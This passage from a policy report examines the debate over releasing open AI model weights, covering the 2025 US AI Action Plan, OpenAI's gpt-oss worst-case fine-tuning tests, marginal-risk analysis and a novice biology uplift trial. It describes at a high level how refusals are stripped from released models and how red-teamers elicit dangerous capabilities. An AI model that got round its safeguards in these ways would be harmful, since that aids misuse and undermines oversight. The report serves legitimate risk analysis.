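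Many defenders of open weights argue that if American companies withhold their models, Chinese companies will publish comparable ones anyway. Attackers could then use the Chinese models, and the United States would have lost customers and influence without becoming safer.

The K3 tests show when this argument holds. If an American company had published a model in August 2026 that reached step 17 of the simulated network attack, it would have given hackers little that K3 did not already offer, at least on that test, and withholding the model would have protected almost nobody. But publishing a model that reached step 28 would have given hackers abilities that no open model had, so K3's existence was no reason to release it. Withholding frontier models still delayed access to such abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly open models catch up.

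Chinese developers are catching up partly by using American chips and, if the accusations are true, the outputs of American models. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns. Distillation weakens the case for withholding weights, because competitors can copy some of a model's abilities through an ordinary paid service. It also weakens the claim that Chinese companies would publish equally strong models whatever American companies did. If an American company published its best weights, its competitors could use them directly instead of distilling the model.

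The loss of influence matters, since American companies were choosing Chinese models for their lower price. But the United States can compete for those users without publishing its most dangerous models. Withers proposes releasing American models around the level that Chinese developers have already reached. This would fail only if users insisted on open models at the frontier, and the popularity of cheaper Chinese models suggests that many do not.

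Withholding American weights unilaterally is least adequate against biological weapons, the danger its supporters worry about most. Amodei thought distillation could keep Chinese models within a few months of American ones, and that preparing a defence against an engineered virus would take years. On those estimates, withholding American weights alone could not give defenders enough time. Amodei accepted that effective safety testing would have to be global and would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thought limited cooperation was possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

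## Responses to the 2025 US AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which promoted open models and left release decisions to developers. Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked the administration for export controls that would have kept the most dangerous models off the internet. Yet FLI and other safety groups mostly greeted the plan with relief, and their published comments focused on parts of it other than open models.

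### What the plan says about open models

The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives mainly practical reasons for encouraging open-source and open-weight models. Startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The administration also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become global standards in research and in some areas of business, and it wanted the leading ones to be American. The plan's section on open models doesn't discuss the risks of publishing weights.

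Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the plan's support for open-sourcing as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

The plan calls the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and gives the government the job of creating a supportive environment. It recommends five measures:

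- Help to create a financial market for computing power. Companies that want a lot of it often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers. With spot and forward markets, like those for commodities, a university team could buy three weeks on a large cluster instead of a year.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), then a pilot programme.
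- Prepare NAIRR for permanent operation.
- Publish a new national strategy for AI research.
- Have NTIA bring companies and others together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

Only the last of these measures is specifically about open models. The others could help someone train an open model, but they could equally help a startup that keeps its weights private. None pays for a large American open model. In 2024, NTIA had advised monitoring the risks of open models. Under the plan, it would help find users for them.

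### Testing and biosecurity

Elsewhere in the plan, the administration accepted that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It reasoned that because American models led the field, their risks probably indicated what capabilities foreign adversaries would soon have. NTIA had similarly wanted to use closed models as an early warning.

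The plan also called for CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship, backdoors and other malicious behaviour. It separately recommended research on interpretability and on how to control AI systems.

The plan's biosecurity passage would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The administration wanted to enforce this requirement instead of trusting institutions to certify their own compliance. It also proposed that suppliers share data about suspicious customers. The rule would not bind buyers without federal funding, such as terrorist groups, but it would give suppliers that want to keep their university customers a reason to screen everyone's orders. Screening helps whether an attacker used an open model, a closed model or a textbook, so both sides of the open-weights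 dispute can easily support it.

The plan doesn't connect testing to the release of weights. Its passages on the two subjects don't say what the government should do if CAISI finds that a model could help a novice make a weapon and the developer still wants to release it. Advocates of testing before release had wanted thresholds that would settle such cases in advance.

### What the groups had asked for

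In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for suggestions for the plan, with a deadline of 15 March. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that OSTP received 8,755 comments, while R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* reports more than 10,000.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the most restrictive request about weights. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed export controls on a small category of frontier models that could, for example, help terrorists build a biological weapon. An expert body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set the red lines, considering a model's potential for cyberattacks and terrorism and assessments by the intelligence agencies. FLI wanted no exception for open-source models. Publishing a controlled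 model's weights would therefore have broken the rule, because anyone abroad could download them.

FLI accepted that many models are not dangerous and that openness can help research. But it claimed that developers "too often" released dangerous models openly. Its evidence was the reported military use of Llama in China, which doesn't show that the model could help anyone build a biological weapon.

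FLI also wanted compulsory off-switches in all advanced AI systems. Someone who holds a model's weights could remove an off-switch built into the software, but a second FLI proposal might avoid this problem. It would require large clusters of advanced chips to receive regular renewal signals from authorized servers, and to disable themselves if the signals stopped or the chips left an approved area. This control could apply to a downloaded model, but only on chips that had the feature. It would also give great power to whoever ran the servers. FLI addressed the concentration of power separately, by asking for stricter antitrust enforcement against large technology companies.

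The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank focused on innovation policy rather than AI risk, came closest to what the administration adopted. It wanted the government to support American open-source AI, except for models with "highly offense-favored capabilities" in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The plan supports open-source AI without making that exception.

The institute doubted that the government could easily make American models the world's standard, because most users can switch models with little effort. Over the previous month, people had downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times and DeepSeek's about 15 million times. Public datasets would also help foreign developers. The institute therefore recommended making American models more reliable and being the first to get them into new applications, since governments and large organizations are slower to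 change suppliers. It proposed free or subsidized hosting of American open models on NAIRR, and prizes for general-purpose models with little potential for misuse even after publication. To win a prize, a developer would have to make safeguards much more tamper-resistant or leave out the dangerous abilities.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a Washington advocacy group, made 26 recommendations, none of which concerned the release of weights. One would still have mattered to open developers because it would have required any company that built state-of-the-art models and had government contracts to demonstrate "robust safeguards" against the models' use for weapons of mass destruction. An open model whose safeguards users can remove might fail that test, but the group did not say how it would apply the rule to published weights.

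In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research non-profit, argued for government testing and stricter chip controls. It cited OpenAI's report that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and estimated that DeepSeek was only about six months behind the leading American systems. If both estimates were right, an open-weight model with that ability might not be far off, but IAPS did not address open-weight release.

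| Group | Request about releasing weights | Other main safety requests |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Export controls on the most dangerous models, with no open-source exception | Off-switches; a moratorium on systems that might escape human control |
| Institute for Progress | Support for American open models, except highly offence-favoured ones | Fast government testing for national-security risks |
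| Americans for Responsible Innovation | None | Government testing; weapons safeguards for contractors; DNA screening |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | None | Government testing; better security against theft of weights; chip controls |

The executive summary of the Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) does not repeat the group's 2024 request to restrict high-risk weights. The group's first priority was now third-party national-security audits of advanced AI. This change of emphasis does not necessarily mean the group had changed its position, since an audit could also provide evidence for withholding a model.

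Some other respondents supported openness. Hugging Face's *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) argued that open models make AI more efficient, reliable and secure. Stanford HAI (2025) listed open innovation first among its four priorities and presented it as an advantage for American competitiveness.

### What they said about the plan

*Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an edition of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, collected comments from safety advocates in the week the plan appeared. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "cautiously promising". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with a lot of it. Michael Kleinman of FLI thought certain aspects were a "step in the right direction", but called the plan a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control.

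According to Transformer, the plan's passages on interpretability, CAISI, chip export controls and biosecurity drew the most praise, along with the absence of a full moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer did not include open weights among the most praised items. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was also enthusiastic about the passage on testing, which he put first among the promising recommendations in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025).

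In his formal statement, as printed in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), Carson welcomed the work on biosecurity, interpretability, evaluations and incident response, and criticized the plan's treatment of state laws. He did not mention open weights, and neither had his group in its March submission. A formal statement is better evidence of what a group chose to leave out than Kleinman's remarks to a journalist. FLI may have objected elsewhere. Kleinman's remarks were not an endorsement, and FLI's request in March was incompatible with leaving every release to the developer.

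The clearest endorsements of the plan's support for open-weight models came from groups that disliked much of the rest of it. Samir Jain of CDT called the plan a "missed opportunity" because it did too little to prevent AI from harming people, but he counted its promotion of open-source and open-weight systems among its positive elements. Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* similarly criticized the plan but supported its promotion of open models. Both groups also supported the plan's work on evaluations, so they did not see openness and testing as alternatives.

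According to a summary by Plushcap, Anthropic's response credited the plan with spreading the benefits of AI through programmes such as NAIRR. That is support for one of the measures in the plan's open-weight section, but not for publishing powerful models.

More than 100 civil-society groups and academic institutions signed a rival People's AI Action Plan, which Partnership on AI describes as focused on public well-being, shared prosperity, sustainability and security. The signatories rejected the administration's general approach, but that isn't enough to establish what each of them thought about open weights. Encode, Mozilla and AI Now don't appear in Iyer's collection, so it doesn't establish their views on open weights either.

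### Why there was so little opposition

One likely reason is that the section neither imposed nor repealed any rules, so opponents had little to stop. Developers were already free to publish model weights. Expectations for the plan were also very low. Transformer reported that observers had doubted it would even pay lip service to AI risk, so a group that found several of its own requests in the text had reason to praise and protect them.

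State AI laws were a more urgent issue than open models. Earlier that July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a major bill. The plan then told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds. Carson named this as his main concern, and the ACLU and Consumer Reports also objected. For a group that wanted binding safety rules, losing state laws would have mattered more than a passage encouraging small businesses to use open models, particularly while Congress was passing no such rules.

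Competition with China explains the safety groups' silence less convincingly. The rivalry clearly helped the case for American open models, but FLI also used it to argue against publishing the strongest ones. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, from April 2025, FLI's policy director Brakel (2025) had also accused leading AI companies of exaggerating when they presented regulation as surrender to China. FLI was still making demands that the administration might dislike.

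Finally, fewer advocates were left to object after the Center for AI Policy shut down in 2025. The post *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* blames the closure on hiring mistakes and on funders who favoured research over advocacy.

These explanations are inferences from the groups' circumstances. Carson and Kleinman said what they liked and disliked about the plan, but not why they left open weights out of their comments.

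### From promotion towards oversight

By 2026 the government was doing more of the testing that the safety groups had praised. That July, CAISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, the kind of assessment the plan had ordered.

The administration was also becoming less willing to leave frontier AI to its developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (June 2026), Anthony Aguirre called an order that set up an AI working group "an important step in the right direction", but added that voluntary frameworks were not enough.

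In August, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials might extend the administration's AI framework to open models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. Sources told the outlet that some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work, while others said this was because the document would keep changing with the technology. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, partly for national security reasons, and AI experts from both parties criticized the secrecy. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether open developers would still make the final decision on release.

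## The reception of OpenAI's gpt-oss models

On 5 August 2025, less than two weeks after the AI Action Plan called for leading American open models, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers had tried to make the larger model dangerous, and they published the results. So much of the debate over gpt-oss was about whether those results justified the release.

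### The two models

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and the smaller has 21 billion, though each uses only a few billion at a time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and nearly matches o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, on core reasoning tests. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes, so it can run on a consumer laptop. OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use them, change them and build commercial products on them.

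The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019 (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*). In the intervening years, the company had come to regard open releases as unwise. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that it now wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable intellectual property private. OpenAI said that open models help smaller organizations and emerging markets, and complement the services it sells.

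OpenAI still considered open weights risky. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company could not add safeguards or withdraw access after publishing the weights.

### What OpenAI's researchers tested

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied how capable gpt-oss-120b could become in biology and cybersecurity if a skilled attacker modified it. The assumed attacker had strong technical knowledge and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the level of concern and fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

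The researchers made a version of the model that almost never refused a request, and further versions with extra training in biology or hacking. They did not publish the weights of any of these.

The researchers judged the results against the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The tests could only approximate this, mostly with harmless laboratory questions, so the researchers compared the modified model with human experts and with other models. The other models included o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

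| Biology test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal to all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
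| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The 80% expert score is based on the experts' most common answers, while the two expert scores for protocols are levels that only about a fifth of the experts exceeded. In the model card, OpenAI put o3 ahead on the multiple-choice test. Wallace and colleagues had used a near-final version of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference is too small to matter either way.

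The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give them, whereas the modified version beat the experts.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The modified model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Extra training made much less difference to hacking. In professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, where a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text, the modified model scored three points below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack unaided. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches,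 and had little to do with security knowledge.

The researchers concluded that modified gpt-oss was less capable than o3 on average. They found that it might add slightly to open models' biology capabilities but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached High capability. In the 2025 paper, the researchers said that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) went further in the conference version, saying that the results had led them to believe the release caused only limited new harm.

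### How reassuring the results were

In biology, o3 was not well below OpenAI's High threshold, so gpt-oss scoring below o3 was not reassuring. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described o3 as close to the threshold. The model had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published protocols. In July 2025, OpenAI also began treating ChatGPT agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology. The finding that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended heavily on its difficulty correcting laboratory protocols.

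The researchers acknowledged that their comparison with other open models was uneven, because they had fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology but had not done the same for its competitors. Fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek or Kimi might have scored higher. In that case, gpt-oss would have added even less to the capabilities already available, but the models already online would also have been more dangerous than the study suggested.

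A real attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The researchers had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, and someone could try to add back the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR pointed out that OpenAI's study also did not cover the possibility that a biology company with more money than the imagined attacker might retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the result, which other people could then modify further.

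### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws, to review its methods. The reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered urgent. It added training data on protocol errors, created the test based on unpublished protocols and replaced an outdated virology test. It also fixed the test based on published protocols, which had overestimated performance, and reran all the models.

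OpenAI explained why it declined the other three urgent recommendations:

- It did not apply a technique in which the model generates several options and picks the best one to every test, because partial trials suggested that it would add little.
- It kept the published-protocols test, which a reviewer had wanted to drop as an imperfect guide to real laboratory work, because dropping it would have left a major gap.
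- It did not estimate how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse, because closed models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of its tests.

The last reason reveals a weakness in the tests. Closed models would presumably refuse many of the harmful requests that those questions represent, so the tests could not show how much an open model would help someone whom a closed model had refused to help.

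METR published its own account in October. It had made 17 of the 22 recommendations and classed six as urgent. It considered five of those six implemented and one partly addressed. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table shows eight. The partly addressed recommendation may explain the difference.

METR recommended that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first replied that it decided through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore could not tell what result would have stopped the release, which was the most serious gap in an otherwise unusually open process.

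The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, so its participation was not an endorsement of the release. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its account. METR said that the approval process had not changed its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request.

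### Praise, objections and complaints

Some researchers wary of open weights gave OpenAI credit for the tests, in posts that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and reporting which advice it had taken. He added that OpenAI had once committed to tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, then quietly dropped the commitment. David Manheim, who said he was "not a fan" of open-sourcing frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, but called this "a very low bar".

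Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. According to thezvi, he saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as meeting OpenAI's High threshold, but thought releasing it made people safer on balance. He was much less sure than OpenAI that the model was below the threshold.

thezvi himself thought that fine-tuning should be mandatory when testing open models, and approved of OpenAI's two questions (whether the model reached High, and whether it substantially advanced open models) provided that a bad answer would really have stopped the release. He still called the release a "huge mistake", mainly because of competition. Chinese companies could train their own models on gpt-oss's reasoning and work out some of OpenAI's methods. He therefore expected the American open models that the Action Plan promoted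 to help Chinese developers catch up.

Interconnects' *gpt-oss* welcomed the same freedom to distill the models and use them commercially. How much Chinese companies stood to gain is uncertain. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were already competitive with gpt-oss on the biology tests but were much larger and more expensive to run.

Many users complained that the safeguards got in the way. One user could not get the model to acknowledge that he was typing the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise". People who wanted a model without refusals could soon download one. Petropoulos and colleagues reported that hundreds of such versions had appeared.

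Others complained that the models had little general knowledge. In OpenAI's test of short factual questions, without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% wrongly. The smaller model got 6.7% right and 91.4% wrong. OpenAI attributed this to the models' size, but a commenter on Hugging Face suspected that the company had removed popular knowledge to protect ChatGPT from competition.

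OpenAI described the training data only in general terms and did not publish it, so gpt-oss, like Llama, does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Researchers can, however, study the models' written reasoning. OpenAI avoided training this reasoning to look acceptable so that outsiders could test whether it reveals misbehaviour. The company also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems.

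### A developer judging its own model

Petropoulos and colleagues, three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, objected to OpenAI making the decision on its own. They thought its approach might seem sensible but depended on a "moving target" and OpenAI's internal framework, without external oversight. They wrote that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

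The complaint about oversight is mostly fair, though it is too strong if it means that nobody outside OpenAI checked its methods. Outside reviewers examined them but had no say in the decision, and OpenAI set the limits of their work and kept its thresholds secret. The critics' comments about DeepSeek and Alibaba fit the later survey by Casper and colleagues, which found published results of this kind only for gpt-oss.

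The law probably would not have required OpenAI's tests either. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. The training therefore used at most about 8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below the one in SB 1047. A competitor could probably have saved money by skipping the tests without breaking the law.

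### When every developer adds only a little

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. During testing, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with its modified version of gpt-oss in biology. SecureBio had already finished its assessment, so this finding came from OpenAI alone. The new releases made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance.

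thezvi worried that this could go on indefinitely, with each developer publishing a slightly better model because it is only slightly better. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning, that a series of releases could bring open models to High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements". The tests might not even detect the individual steps, because some of the margins of error were several points wide.

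As with Kimi K3, withholding one model makes little difference if others would publish a similar one anyway. thezvi accepted this about gpt-oss, at least for direct misuse, assuming that Meta and the Chinese developers would keep publishing open models regardless.

A release can also make the next one easier to justify. In a hypothetical case, company A publishes a model that scores 51 on a biology test. Company B has a model that scores 54 and decides to publish it only because A's is already online. A then cites B's model to justify publishing one that scores 57. A's first release has led to a six-point increase in capability that the tests of that release did not show. Two companies could also publish equally dangerous models on the same day, each arguing that the other's release made its own harmless.

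There is little sign that gpt-oss had this effect on other developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba were already publishing strong models and probably didn't need OpenAI's example. OpenAI, however, used Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 as part of its justification for gpt-oss.

Developers could detect gradual increases by comparing each new model with the open models of a fixed date, say a year earlier, as well as with the latest ones. Comparison with the latest models would still catch large jumps, such as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 in 2026. But neither comparison shows that a model is safe, because the earlier models may themselves be dangerous. To show that, a developer needs an absolute limit like High, and OpenAI's case on that point depended on thresholds it had not disclosed.

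An absolute limit also does little if only some developers observe it. Once one developer publishes a model above the limit, the others can truthfully say that matching it would add almost no risk. thezvi noted that even a rule against any improvement on existing open models would have to be a norm shared by developers. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought safe releases would then probably require better ways to stop people from retraining models for harm, as well as stronger defences against biological and cyber threats.

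## How much danger a release adds

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models that people could already use. NTIA had also favoured judging open models by their marginal risk. But estimates of that risk depend on which alternatives are used for comparison, and there is little direct evidence about real misuse.

### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate what open models add to the risk of misuse. The group included people from EleutherAI, CDT, Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla's AI company, so supporters of openness were well represented, though the paper does not speak for their employers. For each kind of misuse, they wanted researchers to take six steps:

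1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much of the harm already occurs without open models.
3. Identify existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could improve its defences, perhaps with help from open models.
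6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on software that searches for security flaws. Attackers had used such tools long before language models, and defenders can run them too. The researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to find flaws, and judged the added risk low. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably block this use, since a defender looking for flaws makes much the same requests as an attacker.

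Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where they judged the added risk considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use it on a laptop or phone. There were already real victims. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the underlying models from spreading, and suggested acting against people who distribute the fine-tuned versions and the images.

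They then examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk, including a study of biological weapons and Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. The studies could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, though that didn't make them wrong. One team, for example, had shown that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Another had pointed out that the information was already online, but neither fact shows how much the model helps.

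Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations still lacked systematic comparisons with existing tools and models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed four evaluation practices and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers had followed all four practices for only one family, and none of them for most families.

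Even a complete analysis of marginal risk would not settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take over, so a finding of low marginal risk does not address MIRI's concern about loss of control.

### One model, several answers

Suppose researchers give the same laboratory task to five groups of novices, each with different help. All the numbers are invented.

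| Help available | Novices who succeed (invented) | What the new open model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, no AI | 10% | 14 points |
| Closed model with working safeguards | 12% | 12 points |
| Closed model with its safeguards bypassed | 22% | 2 points |
| Best existing open model, refusals removed | 21% | 3 points |
| New open model, refusals removed | 24% | |

An opponent of the release can truthfully say that the new model more than doubles a novice's chance of success, and the developer can truthfully reply that it raises that chance by only three percentage points compared with what people can already download.

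The comparison with closed models depends on how many people can get around the safeguards. If one novice in four can do so, the average success rate with a closed model is 14.5%, and the new open model adds 9.5 points. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that would not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker could get by evading the safeguards. That is a reasonable upper limit, but it makes an open release look less dangerous than it would if compared with the closed model most people encounter. Kapoor and colleagues warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that a closed model's safeguards work.

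Success rates also don't measure what happens after the developer of a closed model catches someone misusing it. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and offering it through an API should compare those two options, including the safeguards and monitoring that would be lost by publishing. A developer asking whether withholding the model would stop attackers should compare it with existing open models. A government deciding how much to spend on biological defences should compare the current danger with the danger if there were no AI, because it has to deal with the total danger from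 all the models in use.

"No AI" can mean different things. Early sceptics argued that language models offered nothing a search engine couldn't find. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio objected that getting a complete answer to a question is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". If he is right, researchers have to compare what people can do with each tool, not just check what information exists.

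### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial comparing people who could use the internet but not AI with people who could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Between June and August 2025, 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions trying to learn procedures involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one common in gene therapy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

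The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the work.

There were some signs that AI helped with parts of it. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the true effect could range from a modest hindrance to a large improvement.

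The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main measure, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

The trial's main limitation for the dispute over open weights is that every model in it was closed. Hong and colleagues had turned off the safety classifiers, separate filters that screen for dangerous requests, so participants may have received roughly the help that an equally capable open model would give. But nobody had fine-tuned the models for this work, and the trial compared AI with no AI, so it did not directly measure the difference between publishing a model and keeping it closed. It also used models from mid-2025,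 which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

AI made a much bigger difference to biology tasks on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On a difficult virology test, novices with AI scored 28% while experts without it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Joe Torres, who worked on the laboratory trial, told the newspaper that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices may not notice such errors until an experiment fails, and some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

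Developers who rely on written questions may therefore overestimate how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory. But in the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people might get considerably more help as they learn to use the models well. The trial is good evidence against claims that the models of mid-2025 let ordinary people make viruses easily, but it does little to show that a model released in late 2026 would be safe.

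### How well safeguards survive modification

Several studies from 2023 found that people could cheaply remove the safeguards from released models, and that was still true in 2026. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said her team had found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove the safeguards from several highly capable open models. She added that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

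Training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, the work Casper described in his 2025 talk. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A keyword filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from sensitive biology papers. It flagged about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The strictest version of the training data left out every flagged document. In a weaker version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it classed as harmless.

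O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and they performed about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the best safeguards developers can add after training. Filtering might therefore also keep well-meaning users from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards.

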